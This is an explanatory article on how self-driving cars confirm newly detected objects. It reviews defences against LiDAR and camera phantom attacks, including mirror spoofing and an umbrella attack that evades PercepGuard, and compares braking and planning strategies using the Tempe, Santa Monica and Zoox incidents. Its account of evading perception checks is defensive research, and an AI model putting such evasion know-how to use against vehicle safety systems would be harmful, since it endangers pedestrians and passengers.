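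In both tests, each false object appeared in only one sweep, after a clean history, so neither test covered phantoms that persist. If a phantom lasts for 32 sweeps, as in the ATLAS benchmark, its points enter ADoPT's history at the second sweep and are present throughout MotionNet's input by the twenty-first. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting flagged points from the history so that the phantom looks new in every sweep. But if the software catches a phantom pedestrian in 95.2% of sweeps, and detections are independent, it has a 79% chance of missing the phantom in at least one of 32 sweeps. A single miss would leave the phantom's points in the history.

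### Checking the motion against the label

PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2023 in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, tests whether an object's movement fits its class. They designed it to detect attacks that change an object's label, for instance from "car" to "person", not attacks that create an object. A small recurrent network, a type suited to sequences, estimates the object's class from the position and size of its box in the last ten camera frames, without using the images themselves. If this estimate differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

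Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) report in *FlyTrap* that PercepGuard detected about 99% of attacks in its original evaluation, with a false alarm rate of 5%. When they ran it on ordinary video from drones that follow a person, the false alarm rate was only 0.7%, but those scenes contained one target and were much simpler than traffic. Collecting ten frames takes a third of a second at 30 frames per second and one second at 10 frames per second.

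A check on movement could be useful even when nobody is attacking the car. In Tempe, Uber's software labelled Elaine Herzberg a vehicle while she crossed the road at about 1.6 metres a second. Vehicles don't move sideways at walking pace, so her movement was good evidence that the label was wrong. The check is much weaker against a phantom parked car, because real parked cars don't move either.

### Camera landmarks and whole images

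*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), presented at the security conference CCS, describes a broader defence. The software picks out small, distinctive points in the camera image, such as corners and edges, and uses how they shift as the car moves to work out their distances. It then predicts where each point should appear in the next image and measures the average error. A point must appear in more than two frames before the software relies on it for its long-term map, but for obstacles the software uses points from two successive frames.

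To check a reported obstacle, the software takes the points inside its box and calculates where they should appear if they were at the reported distance. If the obstacle is a phantom in the LiDAR data, the camera's points belong to whatever is behind it, such as a kerb much further away. The predicted and actual positions then differ, and the software raises an alarm if the error exceeds a set limit. In a removal attack, by contrast, the box disappears while the points keep moving as predicted.

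PhyScout also raises an alarm when an object's label changes but its points don't. Under that rule, the Tempe car would have reported an attack several times before it hit Herzberg, although the actual problem was its classifier mislabeling her. A car that uses this rule needs to treat the alarm as a sign of an unreliable label, or ordinary label changes will cause false reports of attacks.

The checks take between 55 and 75 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. In the same simulation, Apollo needed 208 milliseconds to turn false data into a control command, so the alarm could arrive in time to stop the command. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Xu and colleagues tested phantom obstacles only in simulation, by writing false data directly into Apollo. Their physical test used a small indoor robot that drove at 1 metre a second towards genuine and altered stop signs. The robot detected every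 altered sign and raised no false alarms, but a marked-out indoor track has no rain, traffic or moving shadows. Xu and colleagues also exclude very dim light and heavy fog from their claims.

These methods depend on boxes, labels or positions reported by the driving software, which an end-to-end system may not produce. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a detector for such systems that uses only images from three overlapping cameras, taken at two moments 0.05 seconds apart. A network compares the images across cameras and across the two moments, then classifies the current images as clean or as showing one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or small pixel changes that make an object detector report ghost objects.

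AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds for each. The samples came from a simulated route that the network hadn't trained on, but the attacks were the same three types as in training. It raised no false alarms on the 1,780 clean samples, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17%, or two a minute at 20 frames a second. Sahu and colleagues also tried a simpler method that looks for unusual images without training on attacks, but only the blur stood out clearly from clean images. A new kind of attack might therefore go unnoticed. And because AD² labels the whole frame, an alarm doesn't identify which object is false.

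| Method | What raises an alarm | Frames used | Attacks detected | False alarms | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-TC2 | A box doesn't match the forecast | 20 past sweeps and the current one | 98% of phantom cars, 47–57% of pedestrians | 16–21% of clean frames, in a later test | 24 ms |
| ADoPT | A cluster has no earlier points | 10 past sweeps and the current one | 95–98%, or 85% of sparse phantom cars | 4.5–9.3% of clean frames | 2.1 s |
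| PercepGuard | Movement doesn't fit the label | 10 | About 99% of label attacks | About 5% | Not measured in the later test |
| PhyScout | Image points contradict the reported object | 2 or more | All, in simulation and a small robot test | None in the robot test | 55–75 ms |
| AD² | Images resemble a known attack | 2 | All, for three known attacks | None in 1,780 samples | 0.16 ms |

The detection rates aren't comparable, since each study used different attacks. None of the figures shows how a check treats a real object that appears suddenly.

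### The child who has no past

When the child steps out between the vans, MotionNet's forecast shows background where she is now standing, so 3D-TC2 would flag her. ADoPT would find a cluster of only new points and probably flag her too, unless she was so close to a van that the software grouped her points with the van's. PercepGuard can't check her until it has ten frames. PhyScout needs at least two images of her before it can compare her distance with the reported distance. AD² probably wouldn't raise an alarm, but it wasn't designed to check single objects.

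ADoPT's 4.5% false-alarm rate gives a misleading idea of how much an alarm about her means. An alarm multiplies the odds that an object is a phantom by

P(alarm if phantom) / P(alarm if real).

ADoPT's overall rates for pedestrians give a likelihood ratio of 0.952/0.045, or about 21. But the 4.5% comes from ordinary frames, most of which contain no one who has just stepped into view. If the check flags 90% of the real people who do, the ratio for a suddenly appearing pedestrian is 0.952/0.9, or 1.06, and the alarm is almost no evidence of an attack. If the pedestrian was 100 times as likely to be real as to be an attack before the alarm, the odds after it are still 94 to 1 that she is real. A car that used the overall ratio of 21 would calculate odds of less than 5 to 1.

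Deleting flagged points, as proposed, makes this worse. It is meant to stop a phantom from building up a history, but it would also stop the child from doing so. If the software removes her points from its history because they are new, it will treat her as new in the next sweep and remove her points again.

### Asking where the object could have come from

A child can step out from behind a van but can't suddenly appear in the middle of an empty lane. The car can use this difference if it records which places it could see in the last sweep. If a laser beam reached the road 40 metres away, the space along its path was empty. The space behind the van was hidden because the van blocked the beams. If a beam produced no return, the space along it is unknown, since a very dark or distant surface may also fail to return the pulse.

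When a new object appears, the software can measure the distance D from it to the nearest place that was hidden or unknown in the previous sweep, Δt seconds earlier. To have come from there, the object must have moved at D/Δt or faster. Suppose the sweeps are 0.1 seconds apart. A child who appears 30 centimetres from the space that a van had hidden must have moved at 3 metres a second or more, which is a running pace. A pedestrian who appears in the open lane, 2 metres from the nearest hidden place, would have needed to move at 20 metres a second, faster than anyone can run. The software can raise an alarm about the pedestrian in the first frame without raising one about the child.

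When an object suddenly appears, the software has to check the raw laser points from the previous sweep as well as the areas the sensor couldn't see. Detectors often miss a pedestrian for a few frames, so a person who seems to appear in the open may have been in the laser data all along. The object is suspicious only if the previous sweep contained no points that could belong to it and no place where it could have been hidden.

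If this means the check flags only 5% of real pedestrians who appear suddenly, down from 90%, while still flagging 95% of phantoms in open space, the alarm becomes informative again. An alarm then multiplies the odds that the object is a phantom by 19.

The evidence is weaker at long range. A LiDAR with beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically would send nearly 30 beams through the space a child would occupy 25 metres away. At 100 metres it would send about two, and a child could easily be standing between them.

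None of the five checks above tests whether a new object could have been hidden a moment earlier, though parts of the idea exist elsewhere. OptiPMB, the tracker from Ding and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to objects that disappear, giving less weight to a missed detection when something may be blocking the view. Autoware keeps a map of blind spots. To build the full check, a developer would have to combine such a map with the list of new objects and test the combination on many real cases of people stepping into view.

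An attacker could place the phantom at the edge of a parked van, where it would pass the check. That requires more accurate aim and limits the attack to fewer places, but in those places a car has the most reason to brake for something that has just appeared.

### Checks that work in the first frame

Some evidence of a phantom is visible in a single image. GhostBusters, the image check from Nassi and colleagues, uses separate networks to judge a detected sign's light, context, surface and depth, and another network to combine their results. A projected sign may be too bright for its surroundings, appear in an unlikely place, show the texture of the wall or tree behind it, or lack the depth of a real object. On its test set, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real signs.

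A real sign passes in its first frame, even if it comes into view suddenly. The same approach would suit the child, who has a solid body and normal lighting from the moment she appears, but results from a network trained on signs don't establish how well it would work for people. GhostBusters also can't examine a phantom that exists only in the LiDAR data, because there is no picture of it.

For LiDAR, a check called CARLO relies on solid objects blocking light. If many laser beams pass through a detected car and return from the road behind it, the detection is probably false. Shadow-Catcher looks for the empty region that a real object leaves behind it in the point cloud. You and colleagues cite detection rates of 94.5% for CARLO and 94% for Shadow-Catcher. In the later comparison by Cho and colleagues, CARLO did hardly better than chance, flagging between 48% and 54% of attacked frames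 and 47% or 48% of clean ones.

Denser attacks also weaken the principle. The simulated phantoms in ATLAS had no real points behind them, and an attacker who could do the same with real equipment would give the phantom a convincing shadow.

### Agreement between sensors and between cars

A second sensor can provide evidence outside an attacker's control. In the earlier case, an attack is as likely as a real pedestrian, so LiDAR frames alone can't raise the probability that the pedestrian is real above 50%. Suppose the camera would detect a real pedestrian there in 90% of frames and a false one in 1%. A single camera frame then raises the probability to 98.9% if the camera detects a pedestrian and lowers it to 9% if it doesn't.

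Even 9% is well above the 1% at which braking becomes worthwhile if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false stop. At night the camera might find only half of the real pedestrians, and a missing detection would then lower the probability only to 34%. Disagreement between sensors therefore seldom justifies ignoring a possible person close ahead.

The car also has to compare the sensors explicitly. LoGoNet, the camera and LiDAR detector in ATLAS, did not do this. PhyScout comes closer because it uses the camera to test the distance of an obstacle that another sensor reported.

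In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues propose that a car also check its obstacles against laser scans requested from neighbouring vehicles. For each obstacle in a neighbour's scan, the software marks the area that the obstacle covers and the area hidden behind it. It accepts the car's own obstacle as real if all of that obstacle's points fall inside the matching area, and reports an attack if any fall outside, in space that the neighbour's scan shows as clear.

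The comparison needs only one scan from each car, so the software doesn't have to wait for extra frames, although sending the data takes time. The software widens each area slightly to allow for measurement noise and the gaps between laser points. That margin also has to cover any error in the cars' positions and clocks. Otherwise a real pedestrian could fall partly outside the area and look like a phantom.

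In simulation, the method correctly identified each type of attack that Zhang and colleagues considered. They assume that at most one attack happens at a time and that a laser attacker can deceive only one LiDAR at a time. They also assume that no obstacle is hidden behind another, which is often untrue on a street full of parked vans. If a van blocks the neighbouring car's view of the child, that car's failure to detect her is not evidence that she isn't there. But an oncoming car that can see into the gap between the vans might detect her before she steps out, and could warn the car approaching her before that car detects her itself.

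### Attackers who know the check

Most of these results come from attackers who did not try to avoid detection. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave adaptive attacks to future work. Xu and colleagues tried to disturb PhyScout and found that an attacker would have to shift more than 62% of the matched image points in a frame to affect PhyScout's estimate of the car's position. They also found that small patches added digitally to a recorded image had little effect on the error. But these patches were designed to raise the error, which would cause false alarms. An attacker who wants the car to accept a phantom needs to keep the error low, and the patch test doesn't measure how hard that is.

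FlyTrap is the clearest evidence that a prepared attacker can evade these checks. Xie and colleagues used a patterned umbrella to draw person-following camera drones dangerously close. They didn't test road vehicles. They designed one version of the attack to keep the drone's tracking results consistent over time. PercepGuard raised alarms about 61% of the time against the ordinary version but only 3% against the consistent one, close to its rate with no attack. The consistent version was nearly as effective as the ordinary one at drawing the drone in.

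Xie and colleagues also tested VOGUES, which compares a tracker's output with a separate detector's and checks whether a person's body poses form a natural sequence. Its alarm rate fell from 89% to 52%. An ordinary umbrella set off the alarm 66% of the time, so the 52% is not clear evidence that the defence partly worked. A car using a check that reacts this way to umbrellas would have many false alarms in the rain. The original VOGUES might do better, because Xie and colleagues had to retrain part of it and adapt it to following a single target.

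The attack worked because PercepGuard relies on the same boxes that the attacker manipulates. An attacker who can test a pattern against the tracker can also test it against PercepGuard, and look for one that works against both.

Defenders could make the vision model harder to fool, for instance by training it on attacks or using methods that guarantee a limit on its error. Xie and colleagues point out that most of these methods protect against wrong labels and are hard to apply to tracking, while one designed for tracking is too slow for a drone in flight. A more promising defense is to measure something the attacker doesn't control. A printed pattern may shrink a box in the camera image, but it doesn't change the distance a laser measures to the person holding it.

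Defenders can also combine several unrelated checks and treat an object as suspect if any check flags it, so that an attacker has to pass them all. This causes more false alarms. If five independent checks each flag 1% of real objects, the car will wrongly flag nearly 5% of the real objects it detects. Requiring all five checks to flag an object would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but an attacker would then have to fool only one check.

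## Acting on an unconfirmed object

A car often has to act when the checks described so far have established only that an object is probably real. It can respond slightly at first and more strongly as the evidence grows, rather than either ignoring the object or braking hard. It can also drive slowly enough in risky places that a short wait for more evidence does little harm.

### Braking lightly during the wait

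This example reuses the earlier case of a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 13.4 m/s (48 km/h), with the same brakes and latency. If the confirmation rule needs five frames, the car waits 0.4 seconds after the first detection. During the wait, it can do nothing, brake gently at 2 m/s² or brake fully at 7 m/s². It always brakes fully once the rule confirms her.

| Response during the wait | Speed lost in 0.4 s | Distance gained in 0.4 s | Total stopping distance | Impact speed |
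|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.9 m | 9.1 m/s (33 km/h) |
| Light braking | 0.8 m/s | 0.16 m | 19.2 m | 7.7 m/s (28 km/h) |
| Full braking | 2.8 m/s | 0.56 m | 15.5 m | 2.7 m/s (10 km/h) |

Braking lightly saves only 16 centimetres during the wait, but it also lowers the car's speed, which shortens the stopping distance by 1.5 metres. Together these save slightly more distance than cutting the rule from five frames to four, where that can be done safely. Releasing the accelerator helps less, saving 4 centimetres during the wait if the car slows at 0.5 m/s².

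Preparing the brakes may be a better use of the time. Part of the 0.2-second latency is the time brake pressure takes to build. If pressing the pads lightly against the discs at the first detection saves 0.1 seconds later, the impact speed falls to 8.0 m/s. The car does not slow down during the wait, so a phantom would not affect the passengers.

The argument for light braking is that it does little harm when the object turns out to be false. If the object disappears after 0.4 seconds, the car has lost 0.8 m/s, and a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to respond comes about 1 metre closer. Full braking would bring that driver 3.6 metres closer.

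An attacker can exploit any response that doesn't require confirmation. A phantom that lasts two frames would fail the five-frame rule but still slow the car, and the attacker could repeat it all along a street. Engineers could limit how much the car slows for unconfirmed objects, but the limit would also apply when the unconfirmed object is a real person.

### Slowing down before anyone appears

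If a car enters the row of parked vans at 40 km/h instead of 48 and waits all five frames before slowing down at all, it hits the pedestrian at 2.6 m/s, about the same impact speed as a car that enters at 48 km/h and brakes fully on the first frame. A car that waits all five frames at 39 km/h stops before reaching her. Driving at the lower speed adds about 1.5 seconds for every 100 metres of parked vehicles.

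*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes a planner that slows down in this way. It looks for the best plan assuming nobody emerges from a hidden area, but accepts a plan only if the car could still brake safely for any hidden road user who obeys the traffic rules.

In a simulation, a car approached the crest of a hill, where its view ahead shrank from 50 metres to 15. A planner that ignored hidden traffic kept its speed and couldn't stop for a stationary vehicle behind the crest. A planner with a last-moment safety filter stopped in time, but it also braked hard when the road was empty, then sped up sharply until the filter held it back again. The new planner slowed early and needed no emergency intervention in either case.

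The simulation assumes perfect perception, so it allows no time to confirm an object. With the paper's braking limit of 5 m/s² and a 0.2-second delay, a car with a 15-metre view can travel at about 11.3 m/s and still stop within that distance. If confirmation takes another 0.4 seconds, the safe speed falls to 9.6 m/s. A planner like this therefore has to account for the time the tracker takes to report a new object.

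Slowing down near hidden areas before any object appears gives an attacker little to exploit, because it doesn't depend on a detection. Someone could park a van to create a hidden area, but the car would only drive past more slowly.

### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph school zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

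Waymo says its software detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge" from behind the stopped vehicle, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's account confirms that the car braked but gives no detection time or impact speed, so Waymo is the only source for those two details.

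If they are right, the car had almost no time to spare. With the brakes and latency used above, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 5.1 metres from the first detection, and stopping completely would have taken about half a metre more. At 17 mph, the car travels 0.76 metres during each extra frame it waits. One extra frame would have raised the impact speed from 6 to about 9 mph, and three would have raised it to 14.

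Waymo's own model also gives 14 mph for a fully attentive human driver in the same situation. On these assumptions, a confirmation rule that added three frames would have erased the car's advantage over that driver.

But the human comparison mainly tests reaction time. It doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been travelling at 17 mph beside a queue of cars outside a school. A 15 mph limit had ended 12 metres earlier, and at that speed the car would have stopped with about half a metre to spare. Waymo (2026) says that ReD, its newer model of a competent driver, can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. A comparison with such a driver would be more informative.

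NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), the evaluation covers the car's response after the impact and its intended behaviour near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including its adherence to speed limits. The NTSB said on 3 March that all aspects of the crash remained under investigation.

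### Giving the planner a probability

A planner that receives an existence probability for each tentative object needs a way to act on that probability without braking for every object or ignoring all those below a cut-off.

Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, plan a tree of paths. All branches share the first second of driving, then split into one path for each possibility, such as "the obstacle is real" and "the obstacle is not there". The planner minimises

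Σ p(m) × cost(m), summed over the possibilities m,

where p(m) is the probability of each possibility and the cost measures things like hard acceleration and lost speed. Every branch must also avoid collisions, however unlikely it is. The car can therefore drive mainly for the likely case while keeping a way out of the unlikely one.

The test ran the planner through 30 minutes of simulated driving with about 900 possible obstacles, most of them false. The simulated detector gave each obstacle an existence probability, which became more reliable as the car approached. The table compares the planner's average cost with the costs of two others, one that treats every detection as real and one that knows which obstacles exist. Lower is better.

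| False detections | Tree of paths | Every detection treated as real | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 1.21 | 1.79 | 1.01 |

The tree removed 65% of the avoidable cost in the first case and 74% in the second, and the car still avoided every real obstacle. Planning took 37 to 49 milliseconds, fast enough to plan ten times a second.

In another simulation, the car knew the pedestrians were real but not whether they would cross. With 20 pedestrians per kilometre and 5% of them crossing, the car averaged 10.7 m/s with the tree and 7.8 m/s when it prepared to stop for everyone. With 80 per kilometre and 25% crossing, the averages were 3.9 and 2.9 m/s. Even with perfect knowledge of who would cross, the car would have averaged only 4.2 m/s, because somebody usually did.

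The method helps much less when an object appears close ahead. A car at 13.4 m/s covers most of the 15 metres to the pedestrian in the shared first second, so no gentle plan leaves it able to stop in time. Because the collision rule applies regardless of probability, an object with a 1% chance of existing constrains the car as much as one with a 99% chance. The planner would have to brake fully or steer away on the first frame, and an attacker could force this reaction with only a weak, brief phantom at close range. Engineers could ignore branches below some probability, but they would then have to choose a threshold again.

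The simulated detector also always learns the truth before the car arrives. A steady LiDAR phantom may keep a high probability until the end.

The opposite approach, committing to one confident forecast, is also risky. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* describes a fault in the software of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. When another vehicle edged out of a driveway and then stopped, a Zoox car travelling at over 40 mph could predict too confidently that the vehicle would continue into the lane, and might plan around that forecast and be unable to respond in time. A plan with a separate branch for the vehicle stopping might have left the Zoox car more room.

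Uncertainty about an object's class may matter too, but the evidence is weaker. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) gave the same planner forecasts from two similar prediction models, only one of which can use class probabilities. In simulations where other vehicles reacted to the car, the planner scored 0.79 with that model and 0.55 with the other, using forecasts eight seconds ahead. But the simulator supplied no class probabilities, so the model couldn't use them in this test. With forecasts that every vehicle would keep its current speed and direction, the planner scored 0.72, better than with the weaker model.

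A car can also examine the current frame more closely instead of waiting for another. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes software that tests how hypothetical objects would change the planner's decision, then examines the parts of the image that matter to that decision. In one example, the car was about to brake hard for an oversized box around several distant vehicles. After a closer look, the software replaced it with separate boxes, and the car kept its speed. In another, the software found a car that the first pass had missed, parked partly in the lane with a person at its open boot. An attacker could still make an object convincing enough to pass the closer look, since the software examines the same image.

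### Thresholds that loosen as time runs out

A car can require strong evidence for an object far ahead and accept weaker evidence as the time to collision falls. The formulas given earlier show when this change should happen. At 13.4 m/s on a dry road, waiting one more frame does no harm while the object is more than 16.8 metres, or 1.25 seconds, ahead. Below 15.5 metres, or 1.16 seconds, every frame of delay makes the impact worse, and the 9% limit derived earlier applies.

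So in this simple model the threshold drops within a single frame. In practice, tyre grip is uncertain. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the drop should come at about 25 metres, or 1.9 seconds. A sensible design would start lowering the threshold at the wet-road distance and finish at the dry-road distance. Uber's action suppression did the reverse, adding a wait when the collision was closest.

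This rule gives attackers a reason to place phantoms close to the car, where one or two weak detections are enough for the car to act. Early LiDAR attacks put their false points there. But the previous sweep also shows nearby space in the most detail, so the car can usually tell whether a new object could have been hidden before it appeared. The car could lower the threshold fully for an object beside a parked van and only partly for one that appears in the middle of an empty lane. An attacker could still get the full reduction by placing a phantom at the edge of the van.

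### Adding quickly, dropping slowly

Some designs accept an object after one detection and keep it for some time after the detections stop. This protects people the sensors lose at close range.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) shows what can happen when a car stops tracking a person too soon. On 8 May 2025 in San Francisco, a person on an electric scooter hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, but didn't touch the person. Zoox found that a car that was stopped or moving slower than 0.5 m/s could pull away without continuing to detect someone lying next to it. It recalled the software in 270 vehicles and had updated those on public roads by 21 May. The report doesn't explain how the update works.

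Slow deletion also prolongs the car's response to every false detection. If a reflection lasts one frame and the car keeps the object for a second, light braking at 2 m/s² slows the car by 2 m/s. Full braking slows it by 7 m/s, about half the speed of a car at 48 km/h. Quick acceptance and slow deletion therefore work best with a mild first response.

An attacker can exploit the same delay. If a phantom has an independent 30% chance of appearing in each frame, the chance of ten misses in a row is under 3%, so a tracker that waits a full second before deleting an object would keep the phantom most of the time.

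A better rule deletes an object when the sensors show that its location is empty, such as when laser beams pass through it and return from the road behind. A one-frame reflection could then disappear on the next sweep, while a person in the car's blind spot would stay on the list. A removal attack that only erases laser points would not delete the person, because missing returns are not evidence of empty space.

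The delay before dropping a lost object can also depend on the car's speed. A stationary car loses little by waiting a few more seconds, so it can keep a lost object much longer than a moving car can. But if it waits ten seconds after every detection, an attacker could block a junction by showing it a phantom once every nine seconds.

### A separate emergency layer

A car can also have a second system that detects only occupied space in its path and brakes when a collision is close. This system needs no class label and little or no tracking history, so a label change can't reset it. The Cruise car braked this way after it had lost track of the woman, but much too late.

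A layer that detects only occupied space doesn't show where a person is heading. In Tempe, it would have triggered braking about 1.5 seconds before impact at the earliest, when Elaine Herzberg was first partly in the car's lane.

Zoox says it uses a separate collision checker, with its own perception and algorithms, to determine whether the main system's planned path is safe or whether to intervene (CleanTechnica, *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*, 2026). According to the company's job advertisement, *Software Engineer* (2026), the checker processes raw sensor data using both geometric methods and deep learning. The Next Web (2026) says it can veto a planned path.

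These are company claims about a design, and they don't show how often the checker brakes when nothing is there or misses a real person. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the framework reflects Zoox's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

NVIDIA makes a stronger claim for its Safety Force Field, a layer that can monitor any driving software and block unacceptable actions. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* says the layer's guarantees are mathematically proven. But a proof about how the car should respond to obstacles can't establish that the obstacles reported to it are real, or that none are missing.

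A layer without labels is easier to fool in one respect: a phantom no longer has to look like a car or a person, so a cheap mirror may be enough to create one. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which someone places a flat mirror beside the road. If a laser pulse travels 10 metres to the mirror and another 8 to a parked car, the LiDAR places a point 18 metres away, behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. Randomised pulse timing doesn't help, because the sensor is receiving its own pulses.

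These false points appear as occupied space on the map and can stop the car even if the detector labels them "unknown". In Autoware simulations without a defence, the car stopped for a nonexistent obstacle in every attack, and a following car rear-ended it.

Their defence, also called MirrorGuard, looks for points that seem to lie behind a large flat surface. If the surface is solid, the laser can't have reached those points directly. They should also be dim, because the light reflects off the mirror twice. A mirror that reflects 80% of the light each time would return only 64% of it. In recordings from a real vehicle, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the others. It took 59 milliseconds per sweep on an ordinary processor.

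MirrorGuard delays only the points that lie in the direction of a suspected mirror while it checks them over a few sweeps, and it passes all other points straight to the rest of the software. This is much better than delaying every new object. But the side of a van is also a large flat surface, and Bouferroum and colleagues acknowledge that points near a mirror's edge can be ambiguous. Before using MirrorGuard with an emergency layer, engineers should test whether it delays the detection of a child in dark clothes who appears at the edge of a van.

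### What the safety standards cover

The Next Web reports that Zoox follows ISO 26262, the main standard for hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics. But a detector can miss a pedestrian without any component failing. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise because a design or sensor isn't good enough for the situation, including missed pedestrians and phantom braking. It calls on developers to look for the conditions that trigger such errors and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't prescribe how many frames are needed to confirm an object, so developers have to justify their own rules.

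Averages can hide the cases that matter most for this choice. According to The Next Web, Zoox concedes that a measure based on the likelihood of events can't capture rare situations in which a car must avoid a collision. The company therefore keeps a separate set of tests in which its robotaxi must do at least as well as a competent human. Such a set should include a child stepping out between vans.

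A different standard, ISO/SAE 21434 on vehicle cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks. One team may therefore assess accidental errors and another assess attacks, although the confirmation rule affects both. The teams have to choose the rule together and test it against real pedestrians who appear suddenly and phantoms in the same places.
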